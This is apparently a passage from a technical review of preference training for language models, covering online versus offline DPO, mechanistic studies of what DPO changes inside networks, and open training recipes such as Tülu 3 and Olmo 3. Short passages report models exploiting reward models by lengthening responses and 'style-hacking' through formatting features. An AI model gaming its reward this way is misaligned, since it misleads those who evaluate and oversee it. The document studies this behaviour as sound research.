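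### Why the two should agree in theory

Swamy and colleagues prove that fresh samples make no difference under ideal conditions. If we ignore the reference model, a policy π scores a response by log π(y|x). If reward models and policies can also express exactly the same scores, fitting a reward model to the pairs is the same problem as fitting a policy to them. So if offline training ends at the policy π̂, the best reward model is log π̂.

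The reinforcement learning stage then maximises this reward plus the policy's entropy, which takes the place of the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The right side reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π̂, so reinforcement learning returns the offline policy. If offline training gives two responses probabilities of 70% and 30%, the matching reward model scores them −0.36 and −1.20, and the best policy for those scores gives them the same probabilities.

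This holds for any number of pairs, whatever responses they cover. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the best solution among all possible policies. The misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues study violates this condition, so it could be another source of the gap.

A related theorem concerns SPIN, a method that trains on demonstrations by treating each one as the chosen response and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss, its average update is identical to that of SFT. Pushing down the policy's own samples has no effect on average, because

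$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

### Online and offline DPO on the same task

To find out where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues recreated its conditions as closely as they could on the Reddit summarisation task, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same pairs and had only one extra linear layer. They used DPO with identical settings for both fixed and freshly sampled responses.

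Offline DPO used the human-labelled pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair. The policy wrote all the summaries before the update, so "online" here means one fresh batch rather than continuous sampling.

Online DPO still won clearly, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points above offline DPO's as the number of human-labelled pairs varied, with both methods trained for the same number of steps. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and it did better than a second pass over the original pairs.

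The comparison from the SFT model is cleaner because the round that started from the offline DPO policy also made that policy the new reference model, and the TR-DPO experiments suggest that resetting the reference can help by itself. Part of the gain could also come from selection, since the best and worst of 25 summaries may make a more useful pair than two unselected summaries.

### Explanations that fall short

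Tang and colleagues concluded that sampling from the current policy is important in itself. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how sampling helps. A reward model already determines the best policy, which could in principle be computed without sampling. But their objection relies on a perfect optimiser. A real run takes a limited number of gradient steps, and the responses it trains on may affect how close it gets to the best policy.

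They accept that coverage matters but doubt that it explains everything. In earlier work, adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap with online training, and SimPO does well without a reference model. Their own online and offline runs also used the same regulariser. This last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because fresh pairs cover the responses the policy currently produces even if the loss stays the same.

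Xu and colleagues suggested that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem. When both online and offline training use DPO, it is unclear why the same number of online samples would make the problem easier. One possibility is that redundant samples make a solution easier to find, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even if the puzzle already has only one solution. More samples should then help, but when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, the win rate barely changed.

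Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, since both methods now trained on the SFT model's own summaries. The result is still important because online DPO's advantage from that starting point disappeared in this cleaner comparison, although the task was the same. This supports the finding by Tang and colleagues that offline pairs work best when they are close to what the policy would write.

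The last of these explanations is that explicit reward models generalise better to new responses. They ranked held-out pairs better than policies trained without a reference model, which did better than DPO policies. The order was the same when each model had to choose the best of many new summaries. These results don't explain why the same network, trained on the same pairs, ranks responses less well when its score is a sum over tokens.

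### Judging as an easier task than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. They assume that neural networks can learn simple functions from less data, even when they can express complicated ones. Under this assumption, training a reward model tends to find a simple rule for judging. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal under some simple rule, while offline DPO searches among all policies. They prove that if reward-model training and reinforcement learning are both exact, RLHF gives the same result as offline training restricted to that smaller set.

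In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. The explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish if judging becomes as hard as writing, which the team tested in two ways.

The first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Online DPO then improved on the offline policy's win rate by at most about one point.

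The second experiment made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. A model could judge by this standard only if it could predict the reference summary, and then it could also generate that summary. Online DPO brought no improvement. The policy had not reached a ceiling, since a second pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly.

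Both results fit the explanation, but other accounts predict them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and the coverage account therefore also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that cannot infer the reference text will give poor labels, which would make online training useless on any theory.

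The explanation also predicts that the gap should close with enough human-labelled pairs, because the data would eventually be enough to learn both how to write responses and how to judge them. But the gap stayed roughly constant up to the full dataset of about 93,000 pairs. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that the dataset is still far too small, which is possible but makes the prediction hard to test.

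Razin, Lin and colleagues reject part of this account, the idea that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately because writing is harder than judging. They trained a model to check whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. The model could not produce such routes itself, but its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

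Their experiment measures how well policies rank responses, however, while the online–offline gap concerns the text policies generate. An offline policy that ranks almost perfectly but generates nothing correct is consistent with the idea that generation is harder than ranking to learn from pairs. The two papers give conflicting explanations for why implicit rewards are less accurate, but they don't necessarily conflict on why online training produces better text.

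### When each round brings new labels

There is no puzzle when people or a better model label the fresh responses, because the new labels add information. For this case, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that online DPO can need far fewer labels than training on fixed responses. Each round moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next responses are more informative about what remains to be learned.

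Let C measure how poorly the starting model's responses cover those of the best policy, R limit the distance between the two policies' parameters, and ε be the error that remains. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of labels needed is

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{online}}\approx\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

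With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and 4,900. Poor coverage makes every offline label less useful, but it hurts online training mainly in the early rounds. The theory assumes that the policy class is simple and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If a reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

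Kim, Yun and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using a separate reward model to label the responses. Three passes of offline DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Online DPO, which used new responses in each of three rounds, reached 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. However, the offline model scored one to two points higher than the online model on a science test and a truthfulness test.

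### Refreshing responses at intervals

Sampling new responses at every training step is slow because the trainer and the generator have to wait for each other. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested a compromise called semi-online DPO. A copy of the policy generates the responses, and training updates this copy only every s steps. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy is never updated.

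The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answers, and on open-ended requests from real users, where a reward model chose the best and worst responses. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like RLOO, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The judge was GPT-4 for AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

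| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
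| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every step and refreshing every 100 steps both beat offline DPO by about 5 points on Math500, and the differences between refresh intervals were within the margin of error. The gap between offline and online training was much larger on open-ended tasks, at 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 10 steps was nearly as good as every step on AlpacaEval 2 but 7 points worse on Arena-Hard, so the case for infrequent refreshing is weaker on open-ended tasks.

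The semi-online and online mathematics runs updated the reference model as well as the responses, while the offline run kept both fixed. When online training used a fixed reference model, responses could become extremely short and accuracy fell. The open-ended runs all kept the reference model fixed, so they give a cleaner estimate of the effect of fresh responses.

Online training also gives a policy more chances to exploit its reward model. In the open-ended runs, responses grew longer, probably because the reward model favoured length. The fully online model's score on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on both kinds of task together avoided this drop and scored 57.3%.

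### How often to refresh, and for which tasks

A team with a fixed dataset written by other models would probably gain most from its first refresh, in which its own SFT model writes the responses and a reward model labels them. In the summarisation experiments, this one step accounted for the gap of 10 to 12 points. Further refreshes can also help, as in the three rounds on UltraFeedback, but the results from light shuffling and semi-online training suggest that slightly outdated responses do little harm.

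The number of steps between refreshes is a poor guide by itself, because repetition also depends on the number of prompts. In the mathematics runs, 100 steps covered about 2.5% of the problems, so the policy rarely trained on the same problem twice before a refresh. The open-ended runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps meant three passes over the same responses, and training at that interval was unstable. Refreshing at least once per pass seems a sensible starting point. A higher learning rate probably requires more frequent refreshes, because the policy moves further in each step.

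Some teams may not need fresh responses. Tang and colleagues report that Tajwar and colleagues (2024) found no clear gain from online training when the responses that the reward model rates highest lie within the range of the offline data. The smaller gaps on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena also suggest that the benefit depends on the task.

These experiments involve short summaries, single replies and mathematics problems, with policies of at most 11 billion parameters. They do not include tasks in which a model searches the web or uses other tools over many steps. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger gap on such tasks, because planning makes writing a good response harder relative to judging one. Online sampling also costs the most on these tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids that cost by training a research agent with offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The agent's own SFT model generated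 the attempts, so the pairs start out close to the policy, but they become outdated as the policy changes.

Fresh sampling also has a limit on very hard tasks. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training can only use responses the policy produces. In the route-finding task, if the policy never wrote a correct route, the reward model would have no correct route to score above the others, however often the team refreshed the data.

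## Measurements inside trained networks

In the experiments above, researchers changed something about training and then measured the model's answers. They can also examine the inside of the trained network. A mechanistic account of preference training would have to identify the internal changes that cause the new behaviour and predict when training will fail. Undoing those changes in the trained model should remove the behaviour, and making only those changes in the original model should produce it.

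Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, unlike its weights, which are the same for every text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a text is toxic. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and breaks activations down into a few of them. People can interpret many of these features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models so that researchers can compare their features. These tools describe what is in a network, but researchers have to intervene on the network to show what causes a behaviour.

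### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In the layers known as MLPs, this output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Neuron i compares the residual stream x with its key vector k_i. The better they match, the higher its activation m_i and the more of its value vector v_i it adds to the stream.

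Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this structure to study how DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They trained a probe on toxic comments and looked for neurons whose value vectors point in the same direction as the probe. Several of these neurons promote swear words and insults. DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text.

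DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Small weight changes across many layers shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so these neurons became less active. When Lee and colleagues amplified a few of them, the toxicity returned. This shows that the model could still produce toxic text, but not that DPO had worked by making the neurons less active, because amplifying them could also cancel out a reduction in toxicity that had a different cause.

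Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* using activation patching, which copies selected activations from one model into another. If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, setting those neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations should make its toxicity about as low as the DPO model's. The table gives toxicity scores for four models.

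| | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Original, 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Original, four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Original, one direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.260 | 0.350 | 0.335 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The rest is spread widely. After DPO, just over half of all MLP neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, while the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced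 toxicity more than DPO did in two of the four models and almost as much in the remaining two.

That test replaces the activations of about half the MLP neurons and leaves out those that moved toward toxicity, so a large drop in toxicity is unsurprising. For Llama, the four groups contain 239,460 neurons, too many for a useful explanation. A simpler rule did at least as well as DPO in all four models. It changes the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity according to the probe. Many tiny, coordinated changes are therefore enough to make a model less toxic, but DPO may not make the same ones.

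### The argument that DPO adds one direction

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that DPO mostly adds a single vector to a model's activations. Their derivation uses the same last-layer geometry as the "No" and "Never" example. With h for the hidden embedding and e_w and e_l for the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, it gives

$$\log\pi(w)-\log\pi(l)=\langle h,\,e_w-e_l\rangle=\langle h,v\rangle,\qquad \nabla_h\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-c\,v$$

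where v is the difference between the two token vectors and c is a positive number. Each update therefore pushes h along v, and Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO shifts hidden embeddings in roughly the same direction for every prompt.

The derivation doesn't establish a common direction, because v depends on the pair. Preferring "Yes" to "No" gives one direction, and preferring "Paris" to "Rome" gives another. The derivation also treats each response as a single token, but a real response has a different hidden embedding at every position. Any common direction must come from what the pairs in a dataset have in common, so it has to be found by measurement.

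Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two dialogue datasets to test whether the training shifts the model's embeddings in a single direction. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final hidden embedding from the trained model's, then averaged these shifts to get a vector v*. The cosine similarity between the individual shifts and v* was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. They also computed the singular values of a matrix of the shifts, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, and the pattern was strongest in the upper layers.

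These two results are largely the same finding, since a large average shift produces both. They also don't rule out other changes, because at a cosine of 0.94 the component of a shift perpendicular to v* is still about a third as long as the whole shift. This component may affect behaviour more than its size suggests, since the largest shift doesn't necessarily have the largest effect. For example, a shift that raises every token's logit equally doesn't change any probability.

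Raina and colleagues then added multiples of v to the original model's hidden embeddings. A judge model's ratings improved and toxicity fell, but larger multiples made the answers drift away from the reference responses. They also subtracted multiples of v* from the DPO model's embeddings. As the multiple grew, the model's behaviour got steadily worse by the same measures, and at a multiple of about 1 it nearly matched the original model's.

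The two interventions use different vectors. The first adds v, which comes from the preferred and rejected tokens themselves, so it raises the preferred token's probability relative to the rejected one's almost by definition. The second subtracts the average difference between the two models, so it should roughly restore the original whenever the individual differences resemble the average. Neither result shows that adding v* to the original model reproduces DPO on new prompts. Testing this would be decisive, with random vectors of the same length as a control, which Raina and colleagues do not report.

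### The rank of the weight changes

Preference training does not seem to produce low-rank changes to weight matrices, meaning changes that act along only a few directions. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues in which the updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

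This is compatible with *D-STEER*, which concerns activations rather than weights. If the inputs to a layer have a large component in common, even a full-rank weight change can shift all its outputs in nearly the same direction. Rank also counts every direction equally, however weak. A matrix with singular values of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 has full rank, although the first value accounts for 99.98% of the sum of their squares. Noise in training can therefore make an update full-rank even if only a few directions matter.

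In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested which directions in a weight update matter. They trained Qwen and Llama models with DPO and GRPO and split each weight update into a head, containing its strongest directions, and a tail, containing the rest. In all 12 settings the head grew stronger during training, but the tail never disappeared. They then loaded each part separately into the original model. The head produced most of the visible change, while the model with only the tail behaved much as it had before training. When they combined the head from one training run with the tail from another, the model behaved more like the run that supplied the head.

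This is better evidence for a compact change than singular values alone, because it involves an intervention. But the head contained 16 directions in each weight matrix, and the main experiments used LoRA with a maximum rank of 64, so the updates could not have had high rank. The head is also larger than the tail by definition, so scaling the tail up to the same size would make the comparison fairer. The tail seems to matter for learning, because training restricted to the head did not recover the full result, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

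### Style features and honesty features

Sparse autoencoders can help show what behaviour a model learns from preference data. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter to amplify or suppress autoencoder features at one layer, using UltraFeedback data and the SimPO loss. The adapter lowered the 2B model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58, while ordinary SimPO training of the whole model lowered it to 2.19.

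A language model then sorted the features by their written descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as honesty, ethics and refusal, and "style" features concerned punctuation, lists and other formatting. In the 2B model, the adapter raised style features' share of active features by 155% and lowered alignment features' share by 44%.

These shares do not show which features the adapter needed, so Ferrao and colleagues switched off its control over one category at a time.

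| Features the adapter could not steer | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In the 2B model, removing the style features undid more than half of the adapter's improvement, while removing the alignment features undid about 1%. Per feature, style mattered 37 times as much as alignment there and five to six times as much in the 9B model. Under pessimistic assumptions about errors in sorting the features, the ratios were still about 22 and 3.

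This is causal evidence about the adapter, but the adapter is a poor substitute for a successful preference-trained model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the 2B model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the 9B model, and some of its answers ran words together without spaces. Retraining the adapter without style features raised the win rates only to 2.9% and 5.6%. A method that damages the text this much may rely on formatting more than ordinary training does.

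Ferrao and colleagues call the result style-hacking, but it may have a simpler explanation in the preference data. Few everyday requests test a model's honesty, while almost every answer has some formatting. If the chosen responses in UltraFeedback usually differ from the rejected ones in presentation, the adapter will lower the loss most by using presentation features. Repeating the experiment on pairs that differ in honesty but not in formatting would show whether the adapter can learn to use honesty features when no others help.

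### Six algorithms in three models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They took the difference between a model's activations for the chosen and rejected responses, then tested whether a linear probe could identify which response's activations had been subtracted. The table gives the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer.

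| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read from the activations of Llama and Qwen, but not SmolLM3. KTO and GRPO made them easier to read in all three models. Using crosscoders, Sinha and colleagues attribute DPO's effect on Llama and Qwen to changes in the direction of shared features, and ORPO's to weaker features.

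The models' answers hardly reflect these differences. Apart from ORPO, every method left the average MT-Bench score within 0.3 points of the original model's. On Llama, KTO raised the probe's accuracy by 11 points while the MT-Bench score went from 6.33 to 6.31, and DPO lowered the accuracy but raised the score to 6.45. The probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a model answers.

Some of the internal differences may come from the training setup. All the runs applied LoRA only to the attention layers. DPO, SimPO and KTO used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is low for LoRA, so these models may barely have trained. ORPO's learning rate was ten times as high, which may explain why its MT-Bench score on Llama collapsed to 2.12. The different rate also makes it hard to attribute ORPO's weaker features to its loss function.

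The large change under KTO is odd because the learning rate was so low and the model's answers were so stable. KTO used a different version of UltraFeedback, apparently for the probe as well as for training, and preferences in that version may be easier to classify. Running the probe on the original model with KTO's data would show whether they are. The dataset is less likely to explain GRPO's result, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and the probe on the PPO model did no better than before training.

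The crosscoder results are even weaker. By the end of training, between 94% and 97% of the crosscoders' features were dead, meaning they never became active. For KTO and ORPO on Llama, the crosscoders also fell short of the researchers' own standard for reconstructing the original model's activations. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that establishing causes would require interventions such as activation patching.

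### Whether one direction is enough

The probe results still allow a rough test of the single-direction account. The probe's input is the difference between two responses' activations, so if DPO added the same vector to every response's activations, that vector would cancel and accuracy would not change. Accuracy dropped by about four points in both Llama and Qwen, which suggests that DPO did more than add a constant vector. This evidence is modest because the probes worked best in the middle layers, while Raina and colleagues found the common direction mainly in the upper ones.

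Interventions with a fixed vector provide clearer evidence. In the toxicity experiments, subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer achieved between 50% (Mistral) and 94% (Gemma) of DPO's effect. Subtracting more of it reduced toxicity further but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On UltraFeedback, which covers many kinds of request, the best fixed vector in the Gemma 2B experiments lowered the loss from 6.99 to 5.39, just over a third of the improvement from the adapter, which could use different features for each token. This vector was the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, so one trained to lower the loss might do better.

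A study of reinforcement learning on mathematics fits the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used one sparse autoencoder to follow Qwen2.5 1.5B through training. The features that grew the most were those that marked things like new steps and the edges of formulas. When answers had to be in the required format, adding a fixed combination of these features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Adding random directions did not have this effect. Accuracy changed much less when answers were accepted in any format, so the added features mainly helped the model present answers it could already find.

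A single direction therefore seems able to reproduce much of a narrow change, such as less toxicity or a required format, but the evidence suggests it can't do the same for training on general preference data. Teams mostly use DPO on general preference data, so the strong claim in *D-STEER* probably doesn't hold for typical training runs.

### Claims that preference training is shallow

Raina and colleagues argue that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held certain values without believing in them. Their measurements cannot support this, because a shift along one direction in the last layer could be either a superficial adjustment or the final result of extensive changes in earlier layers.

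Reversibility is weak evidence too. Anyone with the weights from before and after any fine-tuning can undo it by subtracting the change, even if the training taught the model new facts. The toxicity experiments are more informative, because amplifying a few existing neurons was enough to bring the old behaviour back. Yang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small disruptions anywhere in the network could do the same because DPO's effect is spread so thinly. That spread might equally make the effect more robust, because no single neuron would be essential.

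A better test of how deeply training has changed a model would use new situations. If the change is shallow, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests should comply when the same requests are made in another language or as part of a longer task. Comparing the internal shift when the model refuses with the shift when it complies would connect the measurements to the behaviour people care about.

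### Predicting failures from internal measurements

Most of these studies explain a model after it has been trained. The similarity score for hidden embeddings is closer to a prediction, because researchers can compute it before training to estimate which sets of preference pairs will make the chosen responses less likely.

Another possible warning sign is a run's heavy dependence on a few pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) added up each pair's weight in the gradient during training. In 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total weight at first and 44% to 52% within three passes. If many of those pairs have wrong labels, the run could go wrong even when most of the dataset is labeled correctly.

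The refusal experiment, in which DPO made two chat models refuse unsafe requests less often, would be a good case for testing such predictions. Researchers could find the direction in the activations that separates refusals from compliant answers, train on several datasets for a few dozen steps, and measure how far each run has moved the activations along that direction. They could then use these measurements to predict which full runs will end with fewer refusals. Adding the measured shift to the original model's activations would test whether the shift causes the change in refusals.

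## Evidence from published recipes and deployed models

Teams that train a model for release must choose a method, settings, data and a reference model together. Their technical reports record these choices and sometimes what the teams gave up.

### The first recipes

Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and most models described as aligned had only gone through SFT. DPO was far simpler, but the first strong open models trained with it, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, didn't appear until the autumn because it took until then to find the right data and settings.

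The data may have mattered more than the settings. *OLMo* (2024), the report on another early open model, lists DPO settings taken from Tülu 2: β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three passes through the data. These are close to the original DPO paper's defaults. The copied settings weren't especially good, since Liu and colleagues later got better results with a much smaller β. The UltraFeedback dataset, however, was new. Lambert calls it the first prominent open dataset of synthetic preferences and credits it with helping to start the DPO era.

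### Three preference stages compared

Three later reports describe the preference stage in some detail: *Tulu 3* (2024), Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. SmolLM3 can do both. The source for SmolLM3's learning rate is jianyuh's *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025).

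| | Tülu 3 | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 8B and 70B | 3B | 7B and 32B |
| Algorithm | Length-normalised DPO | APO, a DPO variant | Length-normalised DPO |
| β | 5 | Not in the announcement | 5 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (8B), 2 × 10⁻⁷ (70B) | About 10⁻⁶ | From 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Source of pairs | Many models, rated by GPT-4o | Tülu 3's pairs, plus Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, plus GPT-judged pairs for Instruct |
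| Reference model | Starting checkpoint | Starting checkpoint | Starting checkpoint |
| Tried or used before, then dropped | SimPO, plain DPO, PPO with a reward model | Plain DPO | SFT on the chosen responses; judged pairs for Think |
| Next stage | RLVR | Merging of checkpoints | RLVR |

Length-normalised DPO, the LN-DPO of the earlier comparisons, has this loss, where |y| is the number of tokens in a response:

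$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\rho(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\rho(y_l)\right)$$

A β of 5 is 50 times the usual 0.1, but here it is divided by the number of tokens in the response. For a 500-token response, the log ratio is therefore multiplied by 0.01, which is close to the values that did best for plain DPO in tuned experiments. For a 10,000-token reasoning trace, the factor is 0.0005, although the log ratio of a longer response also adds up over more tokens.

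Tülu 3, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 all used a direct method instead of a learned reward model and PPO, relied on models rather than people to write and label the pairs, and kept the starting checkpoint as the reference. Their agreement is hardly independent confirmation, because Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both come from the Allen Institute for AI, SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's pairs, and the other SmolLM3 pairs came from the same two Qwen models as Olmo 3's.

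Published recipes use different learning rates, which vary by a factor of 14 within Olmo 3 alone. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, the previous generation, needed significantly higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe for Llama 3.1. Even on the same data, the best rate varied widely with model size in Mahadik and colleagues' main sweep, which used Olmo 3's Instruct preference data.

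### How the Tülu 3 team chose its method

The Tülu 3 team compared algorithms by training an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback. The table shows most of the runs, with average scores over the team's benchmarks.

| Method | β | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, better of two runs | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| PPO, better of two runs | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
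| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT checkpoint, so the team adopted it. However, they tried it in six runs and plain DPO in only one. Cutting training from three passes over the data to one raised the score of length-normalised DPO by 3.9 points, more than its final lead of 2.1 points over plain DPO. The table has no single-pass run of plain DPO, so that lead may come more from the length of training than from the loss. Olmo 3 uses the same loss and β.

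PPO's main disadvantage was the compute it needed. In a later comparison on the same prompts, it scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and says more tuning might well have improved PPO.

For the 70B model, the best learning rate depended on the mixture of preference pairs. With one mixture, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 72.7 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ scored 71.2. With another, the lower rate did better, scoring 74.4 against 71.1. Some of this could be noise, because changing only the random seed of the model's SFT stage produced average scores from 70.0 to 72.6.

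In the data experiments, more unique prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not, with 383,000 UltraFeedback pairs doing about as well as 64,000. Pairs made for mathematics and code did not improve either skill. Keeping only the new instruction-following pairs whose chosen response passed a program's check raised the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by just one point. The choice of judge hardly mattered, with average scores from 56.6 to 57.3 across five judge models. Including responses from the team's own SFT model helped, in line with the experiments on fresh samples.

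### From judged pairs to delta pairs

Tülu 3's method requires rating responses from a varied pool of models, but few open models produced reasoning traces when the Olmo 3 team was building its Think version. The team therefore used the delta learning approach described earlier. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks for a 7B development model.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
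| More SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses | 83.2 |

The team suspects that imitation failed because the chosen responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from. That is possible, but Qwen3 32B scored 13 points higher than the student, so poor answers are not an obvious cause. A second round of SFT on another model's style of reasoning might also have disrupted what the model learned in the first.

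Scores rose and then fell as training went on, a pattern familiar from over-optimisation, so the team tuned the number of training pairs as well as the learning rate.

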